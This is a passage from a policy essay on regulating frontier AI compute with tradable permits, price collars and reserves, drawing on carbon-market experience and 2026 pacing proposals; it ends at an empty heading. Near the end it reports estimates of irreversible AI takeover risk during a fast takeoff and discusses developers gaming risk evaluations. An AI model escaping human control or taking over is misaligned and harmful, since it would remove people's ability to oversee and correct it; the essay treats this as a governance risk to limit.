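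Borenstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 possible paths for emissions without a permit price, based on the behaviour of the economy, driving, electricity and fuel prices since 1992. They combined these with estimates of what other policies would achieve and how people would respond to the price. The price was at or near the floor in 95.1% of cases, within or above the reserve prices in 4%, and between the two in only 0.9%.

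The price was so likely to be at the floor because the cap was loose. But when they tried every cap from 2,000 to 3,000 million tons, the best one still gave only an 8.1% chance of a price between the floor and the ceiling. They estimated that raising the price from the floor to the ceiling would have cut emissions by about 35 million tons over eight years, or 1.4% of the permits. The 90% range of their forecast of emissions for 2015 alone was 74 million tons wide, about twice that reduction.

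Other climate policies made California's permit price less effective, because the state already required many of the changes the price would have encouraged, such as renewable electricity and efficient cars. Without those policies, the chance of a price between the floor and the ceiling would have been 8.3%. The actual price averaged 67 cents above the floor in the 21 auctions up to the end of 2017. Borenstein and colleagues estimated that a longer programme, running to 2030 with a tighter cap, would have a 46% chance of a price at the floor, a 34% chance of one at the ceiling and a 20% chance of one in between.

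For compute, too, how often the price falls between the floor and the ceiling depends on how much use changes between them relative to how uncertain demand is. In the base example, the collar of 40 to 60 changes use by 20 units and demand can vary by 60, so the price falls between the floor and the ceiling a third of the time.

Demand for compute is hard to predict. Cloud provider Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Within about two months, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. Brokers said that some startups were quietly trying to get rid of servers they had rented, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. But EconoTimes reported that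 H100 rental prices rose in the last full week of November.

It is less clear how strongly compute use responds to price, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose chips rent for $2.74 an hour and the permit price for that hour has a floor of $1 and a ceiling of $5. The full price of an hour then roughly doubles, from $3.74 at the floor to $7.74 at the ceiling. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, meaning that a 1% price increase cuts use by about 0.5%, use falls by 30%. If it is 0.2, use falls by 14%.

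| Range of possible demand next year | Best chance of a price in between, elasticity 0.5 | Best chance, elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest is twice the lowest | 52% | 21% |
| Highest is four times the lowest | 26% | 10% |

These figures assume that every proportional change within the range is equally likely and that the regulator places the cap as well as it can. Compute use may respond to price more than carbon emissions do in some respects, because companies can postpone experiments, use smaller models or limit free accounts, and no mandate has already forced them to do so. But owners of existing chips keep them running over a wide range of prices, and developers in a race may care more about their position than about cost. The permit price would probably be at the floor or the ceiling much of the time, especially if the regulator fixes the cap more than a year ahead.

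The price ceiling and floor deserve at least as much care as the cap. A regulator should not assume that firms will rarely reach the ceiling. If it would object to firms buying extra permits at that price for a whole year, the ceiling is too low or the supply of extra permits is too large.

### What happens without a floor

The European Union started its carbon market in 2005 without a price floor or ceiling. The recession that began in 2008 cut industrial output and emissions, and companies also brought in cheap credits from projects abroad. Companies could save unused permits, so the surplus grew to about 2 billion by 2013, roughly a year's emissions. Borenstein and colleagues report that the price fell from above €20 a ton in early 2011 to below €4 in 2013, which left firms with little reason to cut emissions.

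The EU first postponed the auction of 900 million permits, then created the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. When more than 833 million permits are in circulation, the reserve withholds permits from future auctions, initially at a rate of 24% of the total in circulation a year. When fewer than 400 million are in circulation, it releases 100 million. The EU later decided to cancel most of the permits in the reserve, so much of the surplus will never return to the market.

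The price was still just under €9 at the end of January 2018. It passed €20 later that year, after the EU had agreed to strengthen the reserve but before the reserve took in any permits. By early 2022 the price was above €80. The reserve probably contributed to the rise, but the EU also tightened its climate targets, and expensive gas pushed power companies back to coal, which requires more permits.

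The reserve responds to the number of saved permits rather than to their price. Firms also save permits when they expect a shortage, so the reserve could withhold more permits when the price is already high. A price floor acts only when permits are cheap, and it acts at the next auction instead of years later.

A surplus of compute permits would be more dangerous than a surplus of carbon permits. In the two-firm example, suppose weak demand leaves 10 million permits unused each month for two years, and firms can save them. They would then hold 240 million permits, enough for a single run of about $3.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on top of everything the cap normally allows. Methods would also have improved by then, so each saved hour would do more. A floor prevents part of this build-up because the regulator does not sell some of the permits, and having permits expire would prevent the rest.

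Burtraw, Palmer and Kahn (2010), in *A Symmetric Safety Valve*, argue that a scheme with a price ceiling should also have a floor. In the carbon and sulphur markets they reviewed, prices had collapsed more often than they spiked. A ceiling alone lets firms pollute more when cutting pollution is expensive, but doesn't make them pollute less when it is cheap. They estimate that a floor in the American sulphur dioxide market would have been worth between $1.5 billion and $8.25 billion a year since 1995.

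They also found that a ceiling by itself discourages investment. It removes the chance of very high permit prices, so equipment that saves permits earns less on average. In their simulation of the electricity industry, firms invested less in clean technology and emissions were higher in the long run. A floor offsets this by removing the chance of very low prices. Resources for the Future's *Addressing Price Volatility in Climate Change Legislation* adds that limiting the price on both sides reduces what anyone could gain by manipulating the market. Burtraw and colleagues point out that a minimum price at auction avoids the cost of paying firms for unused permits, which critics had objected to.

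The investment argument for a floor works differently for compute than for carbon. A power company responds to a high carbon price by building cleaner plants, which makes the climate problem smaller. An AI developer may respond to a high compute price by finding algorithms that need fewer FLOP. This saves permits but also makes each remaining FLOP more powerful, and possibly more dangerous. A floor could therefore speed up the algorithmic progress that weakens the cap. The effect may be modest, since developers already pay enough for compute to have good reason to use it efficiently. The other argument for a floor still applies, because cutting compute use is a cheap way to reduce risk when compute is worth little to firms.

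### Updating the numbers as algorithms improve

Better algorithms loosen a fixed compute cap. If they become three times as efficient in a year, which is the slow end of the range Barnett cites, a cap of 60 million chip-hours allows the same work as 180 million would have a year earlier.

The permit price is a poor guide to risk because it can rise or fall when better algorithms increase the capability that a hard cap allows. If people want much more AI as it becomes cheaper, better algorithms make a chip-hour more valuable. With an elasticity of demand for AI of 2, for example, tripling the capability raises the permit price from $4 to $6.93, which makes the cap look stricter. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same tripling lowers the price to $1.33.

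A fixed ceiling makes this worse. With the $5 ceiling from the earlier example and an elasticity of 2, firms buy extra permits until they use about 115 million chip-hours. At the new efficiency, those do as much work as 346 million did the year before, almost six times the original cap.

The remedy is to define the cap and both prices in terms of the efficiency of a base year and convert them at each revision:

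$$L_t = \frac{L_0}{A_t}, \qquad p_t = A_t\,p_0, \qquad s_t = A_t\,s_0$$

- $L_0$, $p_0$ and $s_0$ are the cap, the ceiling and the floor in the base year.
- $A_t$ is how many times as much a unit of compute can do at time $t$ as in the base year.

When $A_t$ reaches 3, each chip-hour does three times as much work as before, so the cap falls from 60 million to 20 million chip-hours and the collar rises from $3–$5 to $9–$15. Permits then trade at $12 whether the elasticity is 2 or 0.5. Firms get the same capability as before at the same price, $4 for the work of an old hour. The collar has to rise when the cap falls because the expected damage per hour has also tripled. If the regulator left the ceiling at $5, firms would buy back the missing hours at that price.

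The rule of lowering the compute cap as efficiency improves keeps risk constant only if danger depends on capability alone. Better defences or a large rise in AI's value to the public would justify lowering the cap more slowly. Pizer's best carbon cap grew over time to make room for economic growth, and his best carbon tax also rose. For compute, efficiency gains are instead a reason to lower the cap.

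The cap and collar would have to change often. At a factor of 3 a year, the cap falls by about 9% a month. At a factor of 60, the fast end of Barnett's range, it falls by 29% a month, and after a year the cap is down to a million chip-hours and the collar is $180 to $300. Few governments would keep to such a schedule. If progress is that fast, limiting compute may be a workable way to control risk for only a few months at a time.

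The regulator also has to estimate $A_t$. Suppose it assumes a factor of 10, setting the cap at 6 million hours and the ceiling at $50. If the true factor is 3, firms can do only the work of 18 million old hours before they need extra permits, so the scheme is stricter than intended. If the true factor is 60, the cap allows the work of 360 million old hours, and the ceiling comes to 83 cents per old hour of work. Both are then too loose. A ceiling can make up for a cap based on a wrong estimate of demand, but not for this error, because the cap and the ceiling both depend on the estimate of $A_t$. Underestimating progress is therefore the more dangerous error, and a cautious regulator would assume faster progress than its best estimate, then relax the numbers if tests showed that progress had been slower.

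One such test measures how much compute the newest methods need to reach a fixed level of capability. Developers often keep their best methods secret, and under this rule each firm that reveals one tightens the cap for everyone. The regulator would therefore need access to developers' training records.

Firms also need to know how the cap, ceiling and floor will change. Inkstain's *Orszag on the “Safety Valve”* (2008) quotes Peter Orszag, then head of the US Congressional Budget Office, on adjusting a carbon ceiling and floor periodically to keep emissions on course for a long-run target. Resources for the Future favours rules that adjust automatically to information on a programme's performance. For compute, the regulator could publish the formula in advance and update only $A_t$, perhaps every quarter. Companies could then plan for a tighter cap and a higher price, and could lobby only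 over the measurement of $A_t$.

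## Choosing how many extra permits to sell at the ceiling

A published formula can adjust the ceiling price as algorithms improve, but the regulator still has to decide how many extra permits to sell at that price. Roberts and Spence put no limit on the number. Several carbon markets limit it, and buyers have sometimes bought a whole year's supply of extra permits in one auction.

### Unlimited sales, reserves and borrowing

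The regulator can sell extra permits without limit, hold a limited reserve, hold several reserves at rising prices, or subtract the extra permits from later years' caps.

| Source of extra permits | What it guarantees | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited sales | The permit price never passes the ceiling | Total compute |
| One limited reserve | The regulator never issues more than the cap plus the reserve | The price once the reserve is gone |
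| Several reserves at rising prices | The same kind of limit, with the price rising in steps | The price once the last reserve is gone |
| Permits borrowed from later years | The total over all years together | Compute in any one year, and whether a later government will accept the tighter caps |

If firms can save permits, a limit on the number issued in a year does not limit the compute they use in that year.

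*Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty* (Murray, Newell and Pizer, 2009) argues for a limited reserve of extra permits, auctioned with a minimum bid equal to the ceiling price. Firms pay the ceiling price unless they want more permits than the reserve holds, in which case they bid the price above it.

The government could instead give away or sell options, each of which lets its holder buy one extra permit at the ceiling price. According to *Managing Allowance Prices in a Cap-and-Trade Program*, a Congressional Budget Office report, an auction gives the government the full value of the reserve, while options share it with firms. Murray and colleagues say free options could help a bill pass but would encourage wasteful lobbying. Options without an expiry date could pile up from year to year, they warn, and that would be a serious flaw in a compute scheme.

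Borrowed permits may do little to lower the price. If firms already save permits because they expect a shortage, they will save the borrowed ones too, since every permit borrowed now makes a later cap tighter. Murray and colleagues therefore expect borrowing to help mainly in the first years, before firms have saved any permits. Borrowing by firms can be more useful. Fell and Morgenstern (2009) simulated several designs in *Alternative Approaches to Cost Containment in a Cap-and-Trade System*. In the later published version, a price collar combined with saving and borrowing cost as little as a carbon tax, and emissions varied less.

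### Doubts about an unlimited ceiling

Jacoby and Ellerman (2002), in *The Safety Valve and Climate Policy*, doubted that a ceiling with unlimited permit sales could last long in a carbon market. One American proposal set the ceiling at $25 per ton of carbon, rising by 7% a year. Cost estimates of the time implied that, with this ceiling, the United States would miss its Kyoto target for decades. Jacoby and Ellerman expected constant conflict over an unmet target, and thought that governments would drop the ceiling before they dropped the target. Industry suspected that a government would use a low ceiling to win support for a strict cap and then raise the ceiling quickly.

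They also thought that saved permits could largely replace a ceiling. Firms save permits when prices are low and use them when prices are high, which reduces price peaks. A ceiling would then be needed only at the start.

Jacoby and Ellerman's objection about linked markets applies to a compute treaty. If countries accept one another's permits, the lowest ceiling among them sets the price for all. Suppose the United States has a ceiling of $20 per chip-hour and a partner has one of $5. American developers would buy the partner's extra permits at $5, and the American ceiling would have no effect. A common ceiling would solve this, but Jacoby and Ellerman thought one would be as hard to negotiate as a global carbon tax. If the partner sold only a limited reserve, its extra permits would stop undercutting the American ceiling when the reserve ran out.

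Jacoby and Ellerman preferred a price to a cap for greenhouse gases, partly because they saw no evidence that the climate was near a threshold. A regulator who fears that one more large training run could be dangerous cannot assume that compute is far from one.

### How large a reserve needs to be

Limiting the reserve adds another step to the price schedule that firms face. The base example with a continuous shock, with the cap fixed at 50 and the floor at 40, shows how much this is worth.

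| Extra permits on sale | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7 |
| 5 at a price of 60 | 17.7 |
| 10 at 60 | 8.3 |
| 13 at 60 | 7.1 |
| Unlimited at 60 | 8.3 |
| 12 at 56 | 5.7 |
| 7 at 53 and 7 more at 60 | 4.7 |

Selling five extra permits, a tenth of the cap, achieves nearly three-quarters of the gain from unlimited sales, and selling ten achieves all of it. Selling thirteen does slightly better than unlimited sales because each permit beyond the thirteenth would sell for 60 but cause more than 60 in damage. With a limited reserve, the regulator can also set a lower ceiling price. Splitting the reserve into two tiers adds a small further gain.

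In *Soft and Hard Price Collars in a Cap-and-Trade System*, Fell, Burtraw and colleagues (2011) simulated an American carbon market over many years and found a similar pattern. A hard collar allows unlimited permit sales at the ceiling, while a soft collar limits them to a reserve. The researchers adjusted the floor and ceiling so that every version had the same expected emissions. A larger reserve lowered the expected cost of compliance, but most of the saving came from the first extra permits. The journal version (2012) concluded that a modest reserve was enough to achieve most of the expected saving.

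Resources for the Future's *Collaring Price Volatility in a Carbon Offset Market* estimates that a carbon cap like those in the American climate bills of the time might cost about 15% more a year without a collar than with one that has the same expected reductions. If a modest reserve provides most of that saving, unlimited sales would save only a few per cent more.

Firms in the simulation could also comply by paying for emission cuts outside the scheme, known as offsets. The hard collar was noticeably cheaper when shocks lasted for years and offsets became scarce just as emissions rose, because a small reserve could not cover the shortage. Shocks to compute demand may also last, since firms keep using a better algorithm once they have it. But the hard collar also produced a wider range of emissions, and a regulator worried about catastrophe wants to avoid a wide range of outcomes.

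For carbon, Murray and colleagues suggest a reserve of perhaps 10–20% of the annual cap, roughly the cut in emissions that many American bills sought over their first decade. A regulator could check the figure by forecasting demand at the ceiling price in many scenarios and measuring the shortage in each. A lower ceiling needs a larger reserve, because ordinary events such as cold weather will raise the price to the ceiling more often.

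They also make a political case for a limited reserve. In 1997, seventeen environmental groups wrote to the American president to oppose a price ceiling with unlimited permit sales. By 2008, leading groups, including some of the seventeen, supported a climate bill with a limited reserve. The reserve gave industry some protection from high prices and gave environmentalists a limit on the number of extra permits.

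### What happened to reserves in carbon markets

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power plants in eastern American states, has had a reserve of extra permits since 2014. It releases them during an ordinary auction if the price would otherwise rise above a trigger price. The table shows four of the auctions that drew on the reserve.

| Auction | Trigger price | Extra permits sold | Final price |
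|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | $4.00 | 5 million (the whole reserve) | $4.00 |
| December 2021 | $13.00 | 3.9 million | $13.00 |
| March 2025 | $17.03 | Over 8 million (the whole reserve) | $19.76 |
| March 2026 | $18.22 | 7.85 million (the whole reserve) | $24.99 |

RGGI first sold permits from its reserve in 2014, according to Hasegawa and Salant's *Cap-and-Trade Programs under Delayed Compliance* (2014). The release of 3.9 million permits in 2021 was only the third, according to RTO Insider's *RGGI Price Hits Record High, Jumps 40% over Last Auction*. In both 2025 and 2026, buyers emptied the reserve at the first auction of the year. Bacon's Rebellion's *March RGGI Carbon Tax Jumped 26% in One Year* (2026), a critical blog post, credits the 2026 release with holding the price down. But RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026) shows that the effect was limited. The reserve added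 43% to the 18.2 million permits on offer, and the price still ended almost $7 above the trigger.

With the reserve empty, nothing held the price near the trigger for the rest of either year. The price was $22.25 in September 2025, according to Potomac Economics' *Auction 69 Market Monitor Report* (2025), and $35 in June 2026, according to RGGI (2026). Virginia rejoined the scheme in July 2026 and brought 1.148 million more reserve permits, a tenth of its ordinary supply for the half-year. The September auction still cleared at $37.65, more than twice the trigger, according to Courtin, Goodman and Brindle's *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion for investments* (2026). RGGI's auction calendar listed no reserve permits for December.

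The states intervened rather than simply letting the limit stand. cCarbon's *Updated RGGI Third Program Review Demand Supply Outlook Post Virginia's Re-entry* (2026), a market analyst's note, describes prices above $50 after Virginia's return was announced. RGGI then confirmed that firms held 60 million surplus permits, hinted that it might intervene, and added 5.7 million set-aside permits to the year's remaining auctions. After the June auction, the states promised to consider further measures to keep electricity affordable.

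RGGI had already planned to expand its reserve in 2027 by adding a second tier at a higher price. According to Mondaq's *Virginia Rejoins RGGI* (2026), the trigger price rises by 7% a year, and the first tier is set at about $19.50. But cCarbon found that permits were already trading at $41 to $43, above the second tier's 2027 price. If prices stay there, buyers will want the permits in both tiers as soon as RGGI offers them.

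California's permit reserve began in 2013 with three equal tiers priced at $40, $45 and $50, with each price rising by 5% a year plus inflation. The market price stayed close to the floor in the early years, so firms had no reason to buy from the reserve. A 2017 law reduced the reserve to two tiers from 2021 and added a price ceiling above them, starting at $65, with no limit on the number of permits sold at that price. The state must use the money from sales at the ceiling to cut emissions elsewhere by at least one ton for every one-ton permit it sells.

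Washington State's first auction, in early 2023, sold almost 6.2 million permits at $48.50 (Insurance Journal, 2023). The next auction cleared at $56.01, above the lowest reserve price of $51.90, so in August the state sold about a million reserve permits. By March 2024, with a vote on repealing the scheme due that November, the price had fallen to $25.76. Voters kept the scheme, and the legislature also changed the law in 2024 to prepare for a link with California's market. A link would make a difference between the two markets' price ceilings more important.

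New Zealand first tried unlimited sales. Jacoby and Ellerman describe a 2002 government plan that would have limited the cost to NZ$25 a ton. The emissions market that the government later created let firms pay NZ$25 a ton instead of handing in permits, and the price rose to NZ$35 for emissions in 2020. In 2021, auctions with a limited reserve replaced this option. Buyers took all 7 million reserve permits that September, when the auction cleared at NZ$53.85, above the NZ$50 price that triggered the reserve. The government raised the trigger price to NZ$70 for 2022, and the first auction that year reached it. For 2024, it set two tiers, with trigger prices of NZ$184 and NZ$230.

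California moved towards unlimited sales, while New Zealand moved away from them. In New Zealand and RGGI, trigger prices close to the market price held the price down only briefly. They mostly determined when the reserve would sell out.

### How buyers can empty a reserve at once

A reserve of extra permits large enough to hold the price down for a year can sell out in a day. Hasegawa and Salant explain this with the theory of speculative attacks, which economists also use to explain runs on a currency. In their example, the ceiling is $25, interest is 1.5% a quarter, and firms hand in permits only once, at the end of three years.

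1. A permit earns nothing while its owner holds it. Investors will hold one only if they expect its price to rise at least as fast as money in the bank.
2. Firms do not hand in any permits until the three years are over, so somebody has to hold all of them until then. The price therefore has to keep rising at the rate of interest.
3. When the price reaches $25, the regulator starts to sell. The price could stay at $25 only while the reserve lasted, and everyone can see that the reserve is too small to last until the end.
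4. A permit bought at $25 just before the reserve runs out will soon be worth more. Each buyer wants to get in before the others, so they buy the entire reserve at once.
5. The price goes on rising past $25, and the regulator has nothing left to sell.

Under the actual rule, the price reaches $25 in the seventh quarter and does not pause there. An adviser who assumed that firms hand in permits as they pollute would wrongly calculate that the price reaches $25 in the fourth quarter and that a reserve of the same size holds it there for the remaining two years.

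RGGI's first reserve sale fits this account. Speculators bought 55% of the permits in that auction, compared with 22% over the previous 22 auctions. They had reason to buy because the trigger price was due to rise from $4 in 2014 to $6 in 2015, $8 in 2016 and $10 in 2017. But the auction cleared at the $4 trigger price, so buyers did not expect a shortage severe enough to make them bid higher.

If regulators sell unlimited permits at the ceiling price, firms can buy as many as they think they will need later. Murray and colleagues regard this as a main weakness, because it lets firms undo a tighter cap before it starts. Buyers of American sulphur dioxide permits did look that far ahead, and prices began to climb in 2004, when the government proposed a stricter cap for 2010. Murray and colleagues calculate that a year's worth of saved carbon permits could delay a cut of 10–20% by five to ten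 years.

If a compute scheme tightens as algorithms improve, firms would have a reason every year to rush to buy permits at the ceiling and save them. In the two-firm example, a permit costs $4 today and the ceiling is $5. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, the formula raises the permit price to $12. With interest at 10%, a permit that will be worth $12 in a year is worth about $10.90 now. Anyone who can buy one for $5 and save it will do so, and they can use the regulator's published formula to calculate how much they expect to gain.

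One remedy is to shrink saved permits at the same rate. If a permit for one old chip-hour covers only a third of an hour a year later, it will be worth $4 then, and nobody gains by buying it for $5 now. This removes the gain created by the formula, but firms could still rush to buy if they expected demand for AI to jump or the government to tighten the cap by more than the formula requires.

### When a few firms buy most of the permits

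The theory so far assumes that no buyer is large enough to move the price. RGGI comes fairly close to this. Its June 2026 auction had 55 bidders, and the largest bought 10% of the permits. The power company that needs the most permits accounts for 17% of projected demand. RGGI's monitor calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 523 for the bids. This index adds up the squares of the bidders' percentage shares, so a single buyer would score 10,000. The five companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute would together score at least 1,000, even if their shares were equal.

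A large firm can use the ceiling to push the market price down. Hasegawa and Salant credit this point to Andrew Stocking, who showed that firms may buy at the ceiling even when the market price is lower. Suppose the regulator in the two-firm example auctions all 60 million permits and also sells extra ones at $5 to anyone who asks. If both firms bid what permits are worth to them, Firm A buys 40 million at $4, for $160 million. But if A first buys 5 million at $5, the two firms share 65 million permits, and the auction price falls to $3.50. A then buys another 37.5 million at that price, which gives it 42.5 million permits for a total of $156 million.

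Total use is then 5 million chip-hours over the cap, even though the market price never reached the ceiling. The regulator can block this trick by releasing extra permits only when an auction would otherwise clear above the ceiling, as RGGI does. Firm A would then have to raise the price of all its permits to $5 before it could get any extra.

If the reserve is limited, a large firm could also buy all of it so that rivals can no longer buy permits from the regulator at the ceiling. Buying a reserve of 10 million permits at $5 each would cost $50 million. That is a small sum for a leading AI company, and delaying a rival's next model might be worth far more. A limit on each buyer's share of the reserve would prevent this if it also covered subsidiaries and partners. It would also stop one firm from using the whole reserve for a single training run.

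### Signs that a ceiling is failing

RGGI in 2025 and 2026 showed three warning signs that a compute regulator should look for: a price that stays at or above the ceiling, a large stock of saved permits, and a reserve that sells out in one auction. The surplus of 60 million permits was more than three times the number on offer in June. *RGGI Market Update* (2026), by the trading-platform company Xpansiv, cites an official estimate that firms with no emissions to cover held as many as 30 million permits.

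When the price reaches the ceiling, speculators may be the cause, but demand may also have risen permanently, or the ceiling may be too low. The regulator can tell these cases apart by checking what happens to the extra permits. If firms use them within weeks, they are relieving a real shortage. If use hardly changes and the stock of saved permits grows, buyers are preparing for a higher price.

The consultancy Analysis Group points out that a reserve can supply as many permits as an unlimited ceiling if the regulator refills it whenever it runs out. Buyers who expect a refill, and firms that lobby for one, will treat the limit as temporary. If a shortage lasts, the regulator should reconsider the cap and the ceiling price at the next scheduled revision. Murray and colleagues suggest giving such decisions to an independent board, because a legislature may act too slowly. A board could also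 refuse a refill more easily than politicians who face an election.

### Why a compute scheme cannot repay an overshoot

Carbon markets have several ways to offset the extra tons. California pays for equal emissions cuts elsewhere. The Kyoto Protocol required a country that missed its first target to give up 1.3 tons in the next period for each ton over the target. A regulator can also subtract the extra permits from later caps. All of these methods depend on a ton saved later making up for a ton emitted now.

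After a developer trains a model with extra permits, it can copy the model, run it on compute within the ordinary cap and use it to help build the next one. Requiring the developer to give back the permits in later years may not remove this danger. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a developer that returns each borrowed chip-hour a year later still has the model, even though it gives up three times as much computing work as it borrowed.

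Extra compute for answering users is more like carbon emissions than extra training compute is. Once a chatbot has answered, little of the risk from the chip-hours it used remains, so using fewer next month could make up for using more this month. A regulator could therefore lend permits for answering users but not for training. This rule would be hard to enforce because the same chips do both jobs, and developers can train the next model on the current one's answers.

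The size of the reserve also needs a different basis. Murray and colleagues suggest a reserve of 10–20% for carbon. Applied to the 35 billion chip-hours a year that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI might use between them, that would be enough for five to ten training runs of $10^{27}$ FLOP.

The regulator should instead size the reserve for the most dangerous way all of it could be used. If it wants to allow no more than another $10^{25}$ FLOP in any one run, and can't limit runs any other way, the reserve can hold only about 7 million chip-hours. It could hold more if the regulator could reliably limit the size of each run. The ten-permit reserve in the earlier example followed the same logic, because it kept total use at a known threshold. A reserve that refills every month also needs an annual maximum, because each extra run adds to the chance of disaster.

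Firms could get around all of these limits by saving permits, so extra permits should expire quickly, perhaps at the end of the month. Ordinary permits have to expire too. The Bingaman–Specter climate bill in the US would have made firms use extra permits in the year they bought them, but Murray and colleagues pointed out that a firm could build the same stockpile by using its extra permits first and saving its ordinary ones.

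Expiry makes planning harder for developers, since a training run can take more than three months. The regulator could sell permits in advance, each valid only in a stated month. A developer could then buy all the permits for a run before starting it, but could not save unused ones to add to a later month's supply. Firms should also hand in permits monthly or even daily. Chips can log their use by the hour, so the regulator does not need the three-year wait that makes an attack more likely in Hasegawa and Salant's example.

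Without saved permits, prices will swing more. Murray and colleagues give two examples of markets that restricted saving. The price shot up in a Californian market for nitrogen oxides and fell to zero in the first phase of the EU carbon market. A compute scheme would have to rely on its floor and its reserve to limit such swings. Jacoby and Ellerman wrote that a scheme without saving "definitely" needs a ceiling. For compute, only a small reserve would back that ceiling, so developers would have to accept that the price could rise above it.

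## Making the escape cost safety work or time instead of money

A price ceiling lets a developer exceed the cap by paying, but paying doesn't make the extra compute safer. A regulator could instead allow more compute to developers whose work is less risky, or make every developer wait before using a new model to build the next one. Several proposals from 2026 take one of these approaches.

### Permits weighted by risk

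Christoph's February 2026 World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for high-stakes training runs. The regulator uses compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which runs count, and caps their total compute. Independent evaluations then determine a multiplier on the number of permits a developer needs for each unit of compute. The multiplier is lower for developers with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse, and higher for those with weak safeguards. Random audits and escalating penalties are meant to make compliance cheaper than evasion.

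Christoph gives no values for the multiplier. Suppose it is 0.5 for the safest developers and 2 for the riskiest, and the regulator issues 60 million permits a month to the two firms in the earlier example.

| Firm A's multiplier | Firm B's multiplier | Permit price | Use by Firm A | Use by Firm B | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $4.00 | 40 million | 20 million | 60 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | $2.35 | 54 million | 16 million | 71 million |
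| 2 | 0.5 | $3.76 | 22 million | 31 million | 53 million |
| 2 | 2 | $3.50 | 25 million | 5 million | 30 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 | 60 million | 40 million | 100 million |

Total use ranges from 30 million to 100 million chip-hours, although the number of permits is fixed. If both firms get a multiplier of 0.5, they need only 50 million permits for all the compute they want, so the cap no longer limits them.

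The scheme limits estimated risk instead of compute. If a chip-hour at one firm really is four times as dangerous as a chip-hour at the other, that is an improvement on a plain cap. It would also improve a price ceiling, because the riskier firm would pay more for extra compute. With extra permits on sale at $5, an extra chip-hour would cost $2.50 at a multiplier of 0.5 and $10 at a multiplier of 2.

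A regulator that also wants to limit total compute could add a second cap, on unweighted chip-hours. A cap of 70 million would have no effect in most rows of the table but would stop the two firms from reaching 100 million. The regulator could instead rescale the multipliers so that they always average 1, but then an improvement at one firm would raise its rivals' permit requirements, giving firms a reason to attack each other's evaluations.

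### When the evaluation is wrong or gamed

Suppose both firms are risky and deserve a multiplier of 2, but Firm A gets 0.5 by mistake. A uses 54 million chip-hours instead of 25 million. At the correct multiplier, the two firms together use 141 million risk-weighted hours, while the regulator believes the total is 60 million. Under a plain cap with no multipliers, the true total would have been 120 million. One bad evaluation therefore leaves the public worse off than a plain cap would, because trading moves compute towards the firm whose risk the evaluators have underestimated.

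Errors in opposite directions do not cancel out either. If 30 million permits should cover 30 million chip-hours, they will cover 60 million at a multiplier of 0.5 and 15 million at a multiplier of 2, for an average of 37.5 million.

Developers would gain a lot from a good score. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP takes about 714 million chip-hours, so at $4 a permit, its permits would cost $5.7 billion with a multiplier of 2 and $1.4 billion with a multiplier of 0.5. A developer would spend up to $4.3 billion to get the lower multiplier. It might spend that money on better safeguards, or on learning what evaluators look for. Christoph acknowledges the problem of gaming and compares it to banking, where regulators require more capital against riskier assets and banks gain by making assets look safe. Developers might also split a run into pieces that each fall below the threshold for high-stakes runs.

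Even honest evaluators would find the job hard. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, calls reliably estimating the risks of such models "a complex and imprecise task". It contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators use empirical data to set acceptable failure rates. Training permits make the job harder because a developer needs one before the new model exists. Evaluators can test the previous model and inspect the developer's security, but the new model may be more capable than expected. The regulator could require new evaluations at several points during training, and make the developer buy more permits or stop if the multiplier rises.

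### Four ways to pace a company

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed several ways to slow American companies, including an absolute limit on risk, with no permits to trade. It lists the proposals roughly in order of difficulty and recommends choosing only one of the middle two.

| Option | Example number | How a company gets more room to improve its models |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on improving frontier models | 100% of compute serves outside customers | It waits for the government to end the pause |
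| Minimum compute shares | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research | It buys more compute, and the remaining 5% grows |
| Older models for AI research | At least 9 months since the model finished training | It waits |
| Risk ceiling | Under 1% existential risk per company per month | It lowers its assessed risk |

Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the minimum shares rely on companies publishing their results. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for all the compute and then give its rivals the results. AI Futures Project still assumes that a 25% safety share would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly. It suggests starting with a 5% safety share and raising it once the rules work.

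For the risk ceiling, several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate a company's risk over a coming period, and the regulator would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company near the ceiling could make room under it by monitoring its AI systems more closely, or by choosing a safer design that needs ten times as much compute. AI Futures Project calls this the ideal regime if the government can run it competently.

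The 1% comes from an example. AI Futures Project supposes that going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. A risk ceiling might lower that chance to 40% without letting China take the lead. Divided among three companies, 40% is about 0.9% per company per month over 18 months, or 0.6% if the takeoff slows to 30 months. If all three companies stayed at 1% for 30 months, the total chance of takeover would be about 60%. AI Futures Project calls the threshold "enormously high". For comparison, the American aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

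The ceiling also depends on judgments that companies will try to influence and that a government could use to punish a company it dislikes. The group's writers seem to have worried more about these problems by the end of the year. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a post on the group's blog, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, and that assessors under pressure to keep going would probably approve such models anyway. Westover also warns that stopping only when a model looks dangerous may be too late, like braking only at the edge of a cliff.

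In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) favour a numerical limit that auditors can check more easily. Companies would disclose how they use their compute and could use no more than 15% of it for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The limit does not directly reward safety work, but a company could not loosen it by persuading an assessor that its models are safe.

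### Paying with time

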